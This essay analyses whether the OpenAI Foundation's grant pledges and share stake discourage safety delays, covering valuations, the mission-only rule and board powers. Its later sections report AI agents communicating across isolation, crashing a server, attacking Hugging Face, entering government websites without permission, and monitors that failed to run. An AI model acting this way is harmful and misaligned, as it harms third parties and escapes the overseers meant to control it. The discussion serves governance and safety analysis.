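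Ordinary changes in the valuation are much larger than the simple delay cost. In September, investors offered a valuation $300 billion below what OpenAI wanted, a difference of about $67 billion to a 22% holder. A three-month delay would cost that holder about $7.5 billion at the lower valuation and $9.3 billion at the higher. The later cut in the target from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion reduced the hoped-for value of the stake by about $33 billion, more than the entire pledge. EconoTimes also reported that revenue was no higher in late November than two months earlier and that the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's internal projections.

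A director could accept market swings on this scale and still object to losing $3.9 billion through a delay, because the board would have chosen the delay and people often feel worse about losses they cause. But it is hard to present a delay as a special threat to the grants when a bad month of fundraising does more damage.

### Setting an accident against the delay

The calculations so far leave out the benefit of waiting. Suppose that releasing a model too early could cause an accident that halves the company's value, costing the Foundation 50% of its stake, or about $70 billion. A three-month delay costs 2.8% of the stake, so it would break even if it reduced the chance of the accident by about 5.6 percentage points (2.8 ÷ 50).

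| Length of delay | Cost to the stake | Cost as a share of the pledge | Reduction in accident risk that repays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $1.3 billion | 5% | 1.9 points |
| Three months | $3.9 billion | 16% | 5.6 points |
| Six months | $7.7 billion | 31% | 11.0 points |
| One year | $15.0 billion | 60% | 21.4 points |

These figures assume a 12% discount rate, a $140.2 billion stake and an accident that halves the stake's value. An accident that destroyed the company would halve the numbers in the last column.

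For a single release, 5.6 points is a lot. If the committee thought a model had a 1% chance of causing such an accident, and a delay would remove the risk entirely, the money at stake would justify waiting only about sixteen days. Most people would want a company to wait longer than that because they are thinking of the victims. The calculation leaves out the victims and everyone else who owns no shares. An owner's financial interest supports long delays only when the risk is already alarming, which weakens the idea that a long-term owner would want enough caution for financial reasons alone.

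The one large incident so far, the July attack on Hugging Face, suggests that investors may not punish accidents as heavily as the example assumes. The company's August buyback still used the $852 billion valuation, but this is weak evidence because the company set the price and it matched the March round. The September offers are better evidence because investors were risking their own money, and they were offering to invest at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. Demand weakened later in the autumn, and worry about safety may have contributed, but so may flat revenue. An accident that killed people or brought in heavy regulation would be different, and there is no price data for that case.

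### What the warrant rewards

The warrant gives the Foundation more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold over fifteen years, which requires average growth of about 16.6% a year. If the price stayed flat for the first year, it would have to grow by an average of about 17.9% a year over the remaining fourteen.

Not For Private Gain objects that this rewards speed, but the objection is weak for a delay of a few months. If the share price stayed flat for the first three months, the required annual growth rate would rise from 16.6% to 16.9%, which is hardly a reason to release a dangerous model. The company is also comfortably ahead of the required pace if the test starts from the $500 billion valuation at closing. The March round had already raised the share price by about 46% from that level, and growth of about 14% a year from there would be enough.

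The objection is stronger against a long pause. Three flat years from the start would raise the required annual growth rate to 21.2%, and five would raise it to 25.9%, which few companies of this size have sustained for a decade. A delay would also matter more near the end of the fifteen years. If the price in 2040 were slightly below the threshold, a single postponed release might decide whether the Foundation got anything from the warrant, and the committee would then face the kind of pressure the group described.

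A subtler problem concerns risk more than speed. A warrant holder gains if the share price soars but can lose no more than the warrant itself if the price collapses, so someone who held only the warrant would tend to favour gambles with a small chance of an enormous gain. The Foundation's old arrangement was worse in this respect, because its right to profits above the investors' caps mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on an extraordinary scale.

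The Foundation also has $140.2 billion in ordinary shares, however, which would lose value dollar for dollar in a collapse. The warrant was about 16% of the combined holding at the end of 2025. A warrant usually moves by a larger percentage than the shares do. If it fell by three times the percentage, a three-month delay would take about $2.2 billion off its value, on top of the $3.9 billion lost on the shares. An accident that halved the share price would cost the Foundation $70 billion on the shares and most of the warrant's value. On these figures, the warrant adds to both the pressure against delay and the cost of an accident, but it doesn't change the direction of the pressure.

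Nobody outside OpenAI can properly check the size of this incentive without knowing how many shares the warrant might bring. The $26.8 billion in the tax filing is an estimate made when the share price was far below the threshold. If the number of shares rises steeply once the price passes the threshold, the incentive in a very successful company could be much greater than a reader would infer from that figure.

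### Selling shares early

The Foundation could make its grants less dependent on OpenAI's fortunes by selling shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than sixty organisations, plans to press it to do this, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The coalition worries that an AI bubble might burst and the charity would lose its money. Selling shares would also matter for safety, because directors who had already set aside the money for grants would have less to lose from a delay.

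If the Foundation sold $25 billion of shares and bought government bonds, no fall in OpenAI's share price could threaten the pledge, and nobody could honestly argue that a delay would break it. But the Foundation would still own $115.2 billion of shares, and a 10% fall would cost it $11.5 billion instead of $14 billion, so most of the "we could have given more" argument would remain. Selling half the stake would cut the cost of a three-month delay to just under $2 billion. To remove the argument completely, the Foundation would have to sell everything, as the Wellcome Trust eventually did with the drug company its founder had left it.

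By selling shares, the Foundation would give up their future gains. If it had sold $25 billion of shares at the October 2025 price, it would have missed a rise to about $36.5 billion by the following March. Over ten years, $25 billion would grow to about $78 billion at 12% a year, and to about $45 billion at 6%, a rough guess for a diversified portfolio. The $33 billion difference would be enough to fund the pledge again. But investors expect a higher return from a single volatile company because they may also lose most of their money, and a charity that wants to fund the same laboratories every year has good reason to accept a lower return. Charities generally pay no tax on such gains, so the sale itself would cost little.

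Selling shares would also reduce the Foundation's influence over the board. Its power to appoint directors does not depend on how many shares it owns, but its ability to stop other shareholders from removing them does. Removal takes a two-thirds vote. If that means two-thirds of all shares, about 86% of the other shares would have to support a removal while the Foundation holds 22.3% and votes against. If the Foundation sold half its stake, 75% of the other shares would be enough. A sale meant to make it easier to delay a model could therefore make it easier for angry investors to remove the directors who ordered the delay, though no more than a third of directors could be removed in any year.

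The Foundation would also have to sell on a timetable. Its directors know about safety problems before the public does, and selling shares just before the Safety and Security Committee halted a release would invite an accusation of insider dealing. The usual solution is to fix the dates and amounts in advance and leave the sales to a broker. But with sales due every quarter, a fall in the share price caused by a delay would immediately reduce the cash the Foundation received, instead of being a paper loss that might reverse. The pressure against delay could rise for a few years before it fell. Keeping each sale small would limit that effect but would leave the Foundation dependent on OpenAI for longer.

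A much smaller sale would protect the grantees with the most to lose, those whose grants are approved but not yet paid. The Foundation could hold enough cash to cover these grants by selling well under 1% of its shares, probably without a listing. The committee could then halt a model without putting any signed grants at risk.

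## What the governing documents let directors weigh

A three-month delay might reduce the value of the Foundation's stake by about $3.9 billion, and a director could easily estimate how many Alzheimer's grants that would fund. Whether the director may lawfully consider that loss when deciding on a release depends on which board is meeting and whether the directors are treating the question as one of safety. Most of the relevant rules come from the attorney-general conditions. The company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it filed with Delaware, makes the main ones binding within the company.

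### The mission-only rule

On most questions, the directors of a public benefit corporation have a good deal of freedom. Delaware's statute requires them to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit, but it sets no weights. In *Profit or Purpose?*, an episode of the Capitalisn't podcast recorded before the settlement, nonprofit-law scholar Rose Chan Loui described this type of company as having "permission to consider public goods". Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University, writing for The Fletcher School, went further, saying that such a company must consider interests beyond its shareholders'. Under either description, a board could consider safety and still give it little weight.

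The attorneys general took away that freedom for one class of decisions. Under paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company's certificate must require its board to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". According to Not For Private Gain, the rule is now in Article III of the certificate. The group also quotes Delaware's condition, which is almost identical but refers to the company's directors instead of its board. That wording makes it harder for one director to argue that only the board's collective reasons count.

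In May 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that the company's directors would have no overriding duty to the mission unless the certificate changed the default. The certificate now creates that duty only for safety and security. On pricing, hiring, fundraising and lobbying, the directors still balance the mission against other interests.

How much the rule excludes depends on how broadly one reads the mission. Paragraph 3 refers to the mission in the Foundation's own certificate. Rob Wiblin read out the certificate's purpose clause in *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025), an 80,000 Hours interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer. The clause begins with ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, including through AI research. It then allows the Foundation to support efforts to "safely develop and distribute such technology and its associated benefits", along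 with related educational, economic and safety-policy work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed every reference to safety from the mission statement on its latest tax form. That doesn't affect the rule, because paragraph 3 refers to the certificate.

It is less obvious whom the rule binds, because the company's certificate governs the company, and Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are not directors of the company. But paragraph 8 extends the rule to "all actions and decisions" that members of the Safety and Security Committee take in that role. The link is probably section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which the paragraph cites and which lets a certificate give some of a board's powers to other people. If the committee is using the company board's powers, the limits on those powers also apply to the committee. Not For Private Gain also reads the condition as treating everything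 the committee does as a safety and security issue, which matters when people disagree about what kind of decision they are making.

Paragraph 8 does not mention the Foundation's full board. Under paragraph 5, the board's directors owe duties to the Foundation, the mission and the Foundation's "public beneficiaries", and must act with loyalty and care.

OpenAI could not easily remove the mission-only rule. Any change to Article III needs the Foundation's written approval, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's consent. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission, but this requirement does not cover changes to the mission-only rule. Deleting the rule would still breach paragraph 8 and give California a claim, though California might only learn of the deletion afterwards.

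### Whether lost grants are part of the mission

The rule appears to exclude lost grants. The Foundation is a stockholder, and a fall in the price of its shares damages its pecuniary interest. The rule has no exception for stockholders who intend to give the money away. The drafters are unlikely to have overlooked the Foundation's stake, since California's agreement depended on the deal being financially fair to the Foundation. They could easily have added an exception if they had wanted charitable losses to count in safety decisions.

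An exception would also remove most of the rule's effect. When the company loses $100 of value, about $22 of the loss falls on the Foundation. A director who wanted to bring up what a delay would cost investors could cite the Foundation's loss instead, because the two would rise and fall together. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Attorney General Kathy Jennings wanted to stop the company's financial interests from diluting the "public safety mission". She would have achieved little if directors could still consider those interests in the name of charity. A commentary in Claims Journal (2026) summarises the rule as excluding "financial issues" altogether.

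A director who disagrees still has a respectable argument. The mission concerns benefits to humanity, and the purpose clause includes distributing the technology's "associated benefits". Money that an AI company earns and a charity spends on curing diseases is arguably one of them. Paragraph 5 also supports the argument, because the Foundation's directors owe a duty to the public, which includes future patients. OpenAI (2025) has connected charitable work with the mission before, in a letter to California's attorney general that presented its contacts with nonprofits and its advisory commission as ways to further the mission "more broadly".

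Paragraph 6 requires the Foundation to carry out the purpose in its certificate. If curing diseases is not part of that purpose, the Foundation should not be spending billions on it. If it is, the director can also argue that the grants should count as the mission both when the board approves them and when someone proposes a delay. In a September review, OpenAI's critics at Not For Private Gain (2026) called all of the Foundation's grant areas, including curing diseases, aligned with its directors' duties. Wiblin had been less sure, and thought medical research "somewhat divorced" from the original purpose unless it used AI. By that standard, an AI model of Alzheimer's disease would qualify more easily than a trial of an old shingles vaccine.

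A charity can pursue its purpose in several ways and still accept limits on which of them may influence a particular decision. A hospital, for example, may own shares in a drug company and spend the dividends on its patients, but forbid its doctors to consider the shares when they prescribe. If a postponed OpenAI model would help laboratories find drugs sooner, a director can weigh that against the danger, because the benefit comes from the technology. But the rule explicitly excludes stockholders' pecuniary interests, so a director cannot count a gain that patients would receive only because the release raises the share price and the Foundation later sells some shares.

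Paragraph 5 does not change this. Delaware's Department of Justice describes the Foundation's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", which includes people an unsafe model might harm as much as people waiting for a treatment. The better reading is therefore that directors are not allowed to consider lost grants in a safety decision. However, no court appears to have ruled on the question, and a director could disagree in good faith.

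A director who wants a release can also make a broader argument that does not involve grants. Under paragraph 4, the company uses the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, to carry out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI says that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how the technology affects society, and that it will need substantial resources. So a director can say that a delay would let a less careful company take the lead, or leave OpenAI short of money for research, and that either would harm the mission. This argument makes all of the company's revenue relevant to the mission, while the argument about grants covers only the Foundation's 22%.

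But OpenAI also promises in the Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain infers from this that the mission might sometimes require OpenAI not to compete. The group had already argued in *An Open Letter*, published in April 2025, that OpenAI is trying to build the technology but that building it is not the mission.

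### One proposed hold, four decisions

Suppose the company has finished a model and its risk thresholds allow a release, but late tests have turned up behaviour nobody can explain. Kolter proposes holding the model for three months while researchers investigate. A director objects that the hold could cost the Foundation $3.9 billion, enough for about 240 grants of the average size it announced for Alzheimer's research.

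The Safety and Security Committee had four members in November 2025, three of them also company directors, and Christiano has since joined. Under paragraph 9, a contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Paragraph 11 lets the committee overrule the thresholds, so it can act without proof that the model is dangerous. On the better reading, a member may not cite the lost grants, because the mission-only rule covers members' decisions. A member may point out that doctors are waiting to use the model. The committee could also lawfully turn Kolter down. It has explicit power to halt a release, but none of the conditions lists circumstances in which it must, so only the members' general duty to the mission could require a halt.

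Management might bring the hold to the company's board before the committee has decided anything. If the board takes it up as a safety issue, the mission-only rule clearly applies. The directors are not allowed to weigh the lost grants, the lost revenue, the effect on a stock-market listing or the $35 billion that Amazon has made conditional on a listing. They may weigh the danger, the good the model would do and the mission version of the argument about competitors. Even if the board voted to release the model, the committee could still stop it.

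Management might instead describe the three months as a product decision. The board would then discuss the unexplained behaviour as a quality problem, along with advertising and data-centre capacity. The directors would be balancing interests again, and any of them could openly cite the lost grants as a loss to both a stockholder and the public. Under Delaware law, informed directors with no personal interest in the outcome meet their duty unless no person of sound judgement would have approved their decision. The model, the risk and the money would be the same as before, but directors could now consider the lost grants, which were previously off limits.

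In practice, then, whether a question is labelled "safety and security" may matter more than any argument about what the mission means. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had not disclosed how it interprets the phrase, and that it could easily do so by publishing the contract with the committee. Whitmer thinks one can at least argue that the committee decides its own remit. The wording of paragraph 8 supports him. If everything the committee does counts as a safety issue, its members could bring a disputed question within their remit by taking it up.

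The directors would have to know about a launch first. Kolter receives everything the company regularly shares with its board, so he should hear of a launch that the board discusses. He might not hear of one that the chief executive decides on without asking the board.

**The Foundation's board.** The full board has no routine vote on releases, but opponents of the hold might ask it to intervene. It granted the committee its powers, and a board can normally change powers it has granted, although the Foundation must give California advance notice of any material change. Directors have the most room to discuss grants here, and may lawfully mention how the hold would reduce the money available for them. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to "advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The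 Foundation's shares are almost its only asset, so a director who never considered their value would be careless.

Acting on it would be much harder to defend. Charities protect their assets to serve their goals, and the Foundation's goal begins with making the technology benefit everyone. A board that weakened its own safety committee to support the share price would have to explain why the grants served that goal better than caution did. It would also be using the Foundation's looser rules to avoid the stricter ones it had accepted for the company, and an attorney general would probably treat that as a breach. The $3.9 billion figure is better suited to the Foundation board's other decisions, such as how many shares to sell each year.

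Nine of the eleven directors could hear the figure as Foundation directors and then vote under the mission-only rule as company directors. Delaware's supreme court held in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) that holding two directorships does not dilute the duty owed to either corporation. Paragraph 21 accordingly requires directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The training can teach them which rule applies in which meeting, but directors who have heard the figure will still know it when they vote.

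Paragraph 14, which led to Christiano's appointment, deals with the overlap more directly, but its wording is unclear. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP director", where NFP means the nonprofit. If "current" means already on the board when OpenAI signed, Christiano would not count, because he joined later. Delaware's summary of its own condition calls only for two directors who are not on the company's board, and the *OpenAI Report Card*, though written by critics, accepts that his appointment was enough.

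### Who could object

If directors rejected a hold because it would mean lost grants, the attorneys general would have the clearest right to object. California could sue over the memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court. Delaware's attorney general represents the Foundation's beneficiaries and could sue its directors for breach of duty. Not For Private Gain argues that both officials could in principle step in if the committee released a dangerous model for commercial reasons. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta said that the concessions would ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose and that "safety will be prioritized". He did not say what should happen when a safety delay reduces the value of those assets, though the mission-only rule strongly suggests that safety should still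 come first.

The attorneys general would have trouble acting in time, because the public would probably be using a disputed model by the time officials learned of its release. Senior company managers must be available to California's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year, but paragraph 18 does not mention the safety committee. The state can charge the Foundation for outside experts when it reviews a major corporate change, such as a sale of control. This provision does not cover model releases, so California would apparently have to pay for its own technical advice on them.

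Shareholders could also sue, although Whitmer said in 2025 that there was no reported case of shareholders enforcing a public benefit corporation's mission. To enforce the ordinary balancing duty in Delaware, they must together hold at least 2% of the shares, which is about $17 billion of stock at a valuation of $852 billion. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, so a listing would allow many more investors to sue. Whitmer thinks the mission-only rule would improve their chances, because a judge would have a definite standard to apply. But it would be hard to find a plaintiff, because shareholders usually want their shares to rise and few will pay lawyers to obtain a slower release.

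Investors who want faster releases can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain cites Article V of the certificate for the right of shareholders other than the Foundation to do so by a two-thirds vote. Obsolete, a newsletter whose author obtained the certificate, reported that only the Foundation could remove directors, but California's memorandum gives the Foundation "sole power and authority" only over appointments. Shareholders could remove at most a third of the board each year, or three of nine directors, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

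Investors cannot vote anyone off the safety committee. If they removed Adam D'Angelo from the company's board, he could still sit on the Foundation's board and on the committee, and he could still vote to halt the next model. A removal campaign would not give investors control over safety decisions, but it would be unpleasant and public, and some directors might give way to avoid one.

Nobody has a comparable claim against directors who vote to delay. An investor suing over lost profits would be faulting them for ignoring something they were required to ignore, and hopeful grant applicants have no legal claim at all. A director whose main fear is a lawsuit therefore has more reason to support a delay than to oppose it. If the pledges make directors reluctant to delay, it is not because directors could be held liable for the lost grants.

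### Whether the committee will use its power

The committee can stop a product worth billions of dollars, but its members must be willing to. Wiblin suggested to Whitmer in November 2025 that they would need "intestinal fortitude", and Whitmer adopted the phrase. He said the members had been given authority and access, and it was up to them to use both. He called the committee a good team for the job and was glad that Sam Altman had left it, but he worried about four volunteer directors overseeing the company without staff of their own, which he called "a big failure mode".

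Ten months later, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to support its oversight of the company, although it had hired several people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. The group gave the committee some credit for at least using its power, because Kolter had testified that it formally requested two delays.

Paragraph 13 of the conditions addresses the lack of staff by requiring the company to give the Foundation reasonable help from its employees, along with access to its research and models, free of charge. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. But most of the board's members also direct the company, and employees on loan to the committee would be checking their own employer's work. Independent staff would cost the Foundation very little compared with its grants.

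OpenAI presents the shared directors as an advantage. In *Our structure*, it says they avoid "fragmented governance" and help the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success advance together. It calls the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. When Christiano joined, the OpenAI Foundation said its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

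The argument about fragmentation is somewhat persuasive for ordinary business, where two hostile boards could paralyse a company. It is much weaker for safety, because the attorneys general made the Foundation's committee separate so that it could disagree.

### Motives that nobody writes down

Unlike most of the other conditions, the mission-only rule restricts directors' reasoning. Nobody can check what a director had in mind when voting on a release, the way anyone can check whether Kolter sits on the company's board. The same vote could be lawful or unlawful depending on the director's reasons, and most people act for more than one reason.

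Anyone who challenged such a vote would need evidence to overcome the business judgement rule, the courts' presumption that directors acted honestly and on adequate information. The minutes would probably not provide it, because lawyers who know paragraph 8 would help to write them and there is nearly always a genuine mission reason for releasing a useful model. Shareholders can ask to inspect a company's records, but since 2025 Delaware law has mostly limited them to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which would not include an informal remark about the Alzheimer's programme.

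Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require the committee to document its decisions as it makes them, with evidence that it considered only the mission. This would help somewhat, though directors would still choose which reasons to write down. Members would need to have reasons for each decision, and an official could compare those reasons from one release to the next. For example, the official could ask why the same kind of test result justified caution in a quiet month but release in the month before a share sale.

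The rule probably controls what directors say better than what they feel. A director who mentioned cures as an excuse in a safety discussion would create evidence of a breach in front of Kolter and Christiano, while one who silently worried about the grants would create none. So if the pledges do work against delay, the minutes of a safety decision will probably contain little sign of it, and the absence of such remarks would be weak evidence that the pledges had no effect. The rule does not apply to speeches, interviews or blog posts, where OpenAI's leaders remain free to argue that faster progress in AI will bring faster cures.

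## What OpenAI's leaders have said and done when safety and speed conflicted

If OpenAI's executives, directors and lawyers think lost grants are a good reason not to slow down, they are most likely to show it where they make their case, in court, in letters to regulators and in the press. Their statements are relevant to the fourth step of the argument, whether directors feel the loss or cite it, and their actions when a model looked unsafe are relevant to the fifth, whether the loss changes a decision.

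### Where OpenAI has used the charity argument

The fullest version dates from May 2025, five months before the $25 billion pledge. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned California's attorney general to block the restructuring and have the nonprofit's assets properly valued and transferred to charities independent of OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), two outside lawyers replied that the nonprofit's new shares would make it "potentially the best-resourced charitable organization in history", with charitable funding "commensurate with [the company's] revenues and profits".

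That ties the grants to OpenAI's sales more tightly than Taylor did in October 2025, when he linked them to the value of the stake. If giving follows revenue, anything that cuts revenue, such as a safety delay, would also reduce giving. The lawyers did not draw that conclusion. They were opposing a legal block on the restructuring, and the petitioners had not asked OpenAI to hold back a model.

The lawyers justified OpenAI's need for capital by pointing to competition. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion, and many potential investors had declined to back OpenAI because of its unusual structure. The lawyers wrote that if OpenAI could not keep up with better-funded companies, it would be less able to ensure beneficial AI. A director could draw much the same argument from the Charter to oppose a delay, and it doesn't depend on grants.

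Charity came up again a year later in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accused its leaders of abandoning the charity he had funded. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy answered that accusation by telling the court about the Foundation's roughly $200 billion in assets. Her point did not concern slowing down. The suit did not undo the restructuring, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation still held the special shares that let it appoint the company's directors.

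Taylor's testimony at the trial is more revealing. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He said research and safety were the company's job and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected that this leaves out the Foundation's duty to oversee the company. In fairness, the question was about researchers, and the Foundation employs none. But Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company. If the Foundation's directors think of it mainly as a grantmaker, the grants could weaken its oversight by taking up meetings and staff, even if nobody weighs them against a delay. The Foundation's hiring fits this worry, since it recruited grant-makers before anyone known to support the Safety and Security Committee.

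The lawsuits of November 2026 give OpenAI a better opportunity to argue that slowing down would reduce charitable funding. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI and four other developers in San Francisco, seeking to stop further development of the most advanced models. A judge deciding whether to order a halt normally weighs the harm it would do to the defendant and the public, so OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably point to Alzheimer's research that would lose its funding. Defendants in California usually have thirty days after being served to respond, so the first formal answers are due in mid-December at the earliest.

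### How carefully OpenAI has guarded the giving

If the directors felt a strong obligation to future grantees, they would presumably hurry to spend the money and take care to protect it. Their record on both is mixed.

Not For Private Gain noted that the $1 billion planned for the year from March 2026 is less than 1% of the Foundation's wealth. It found the pace surprising because Altman had said he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system he would call artificial general intelligence. If he believed that, money spent soon would matter far more than money spent in 2035. New foundations often start slowly, and this one has reportedly sped up since. But the board made its first full-time hires five months after the restructuring, and it would probably have hired sooner if its promises had put it under heavy pressure.

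The group also questioned what the Foundation has been asked to pay for. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from corporate funds, so OpenAI's charity may have covered a cost that the company's competitors treat as a business expense.

OpenAI has proposed that AI companies each give the US government a 5% shareholding. Five per cent of OpenAI was worth about $43 billion at the March valuation, far more than the whole pledge. By September, the company had not clarified whether it would issue new shares, which would dilute every owner, or take existing ones, possibly from the Foundation. Executives who thought of the Foundation's stake as money promised to patients could easily have said that the shares would not come from it.

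This record makes it less likely that OpenAI's leaders as a group care enough about the grants to take a risk they would otherwise refuse, though an individual director may still care about them.

### Five decisions with something to lose

The table lists the public cases that come closest to a conflict between money and either safety or the board's authority. OpenAI did not publicly give lost grants as a reason for its decision in any of them.

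| Case | What was at risk | Who decided | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, November 2023 | A sale of employees' shares | The nonprofit's board | No model held back |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Early sales | The company, at the government's request | Limited release at first |
| Cyber tests, June and July 2026 | The testing schedule | Company staff | Tests resumed after warnings |
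| Training pauses, August 2026 | Time lost to competitors | The company | Some training stopped for days or weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Sales and investors' confidence | The company | Release held back |

**The 2023 dismissal** of Altman is useful mainly as a baseline, because the nonprofit had then made no large pledge and held only a small ordinary stake. When the board removed him, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. They wrote that the board had said letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

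So that board was willing, at least in principle, to write off the company's entire value. Some of the pressure came from people who would have lost money and some from people who simply wanted their chief executive back, and outsiders still disagree about how much came from each. The petitioners of 2025 blamed the employees' financial interests. OpenAI's lawyers replied that there was "zero support" for this claim and that the staff were sincere. The share sale went ahead after Altman returned.

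A pledge would have given the directors one more group to disappoint, but it probably would not have made much difference, since they lost within days without one. The case therefore offers some support for the view that commercial pressure is enough to explain OpenAI's conduct. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the independent review found that safety concerns had not prompted the dismissal.

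**The limited release of GPT-5.6** slowed a product down, but at the US government's request. OpenAI had signed a contract with the Pentagon in February, and a company that needs the goodwill of a customer and regulator can lose more by refusing such a request than by accepting a few weeks of smaller sales. A director thinking only of the share price might well have agreed to it, so the case is almost no evidence of how the board would treat a safety warning that only OpenAI's own staff had seen.

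### What the safety committee has delayed

The best evidence about the Safety and Security Committee comes from Kolter's sworn testimony on 12 May 2026. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said models had been held up many other times while the committee waited for information it had requested before its final review. Asked about resistance, he said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

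This is evidence that at least some delays met no pushback, and presumably that no director argued they would reduce the Foundation's grants. Kolter is the person most likely to have heard such an argument, but as the committee's chair and a witness in a case against OpenAI, he also had reasons to describe the committee as effective. We would also expect no pushback if the committee asked only for short delays that cost little.

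Not For Private Gain noted that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. Kolter has chaired the committee since September 2024, more than a year before the pledge and the present stake existed, so both formal requests could predate them. It is quite possible that the committee has formally delayed something since October 2025, but this is not established. Public accounts of the later pauses do not credit the committee with ordering them.

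The committee can halt a release outright as well as make requests, but Kolter's account does not include a case where the company refused a request and the committee had to insist. Such a case would be the real test of the power the attorneys general preserved.

### Before and after the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave OpenAI several chances to stop beforehand. Not For Private Gain's September chronology, assembled from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports, runs roughly as follows:

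- From 12 May, agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised board. An OpenAI team noticed the exchanges that month but did not grasp their significance.
- On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".
- On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July.
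- Some days later, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, had not run on these evaluations.

On the available evidence, employees made these choices, and the group could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier failures. An engineer deciding whether to restart a test in July was probably thinking about the server or deadlines, not the Foundation's Alzheimer's programme. The five-step argument concerns directors, but many of the decisions that determine how safely OpenAI works never reach them. Even a board under no pressure from its pledges might have learned of this decision too late.

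OpenAI slowed down afterwards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons: the attack, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at a level the company classes as critical. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it also moved resources towards safety.

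OpenAI had already promised something like the August pause, which affects how much credit the company deserves for it. Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge dangerous abilities, OpenAI commits to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level until it has suitable safeguards. Not For Private Gain added that the framework did not specify those safeguards, which left staff to devise them under pressure. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the slowdown, and had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

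### Two readings of the autumn

Throughout September, OpenAI's leaders talked about slowing down. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued that laboratories may have to slow down as AI takes over more research and monitoring becomes less reliable. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Late in the month, OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission.

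Then, on 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. It is unclear whether OpenAI postponed or cancelled the release. Beaumont called it a delay, but the Otago Daily Times headline was *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, so customers waited about seven weeks at most for a successor.

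This is the strongest case against the idea that the pledges stop OpenAI from slowing down. The company was trying to raise money that month from investors who were offering less than it wanted, and holding back its flagship model risked lowering their offers further. On the assumptions used earlier for a three-month delay, a seven-week delay would have reduced the value of the Foundation's stake by about $2.1 billion, or more than 8% of the pledge. The actual loss was probably much smaller because GPT-6 Astra remained on sale. Still, the company accepted some loss, and the Foundation's board, whatever its view, did not prevent the delay.

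OpenAI had other reasons to wait, however. AI executives were due at the White House the next day, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already opened an investigation. The company was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reported that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. It therefore had less to lose by postponing its next product.

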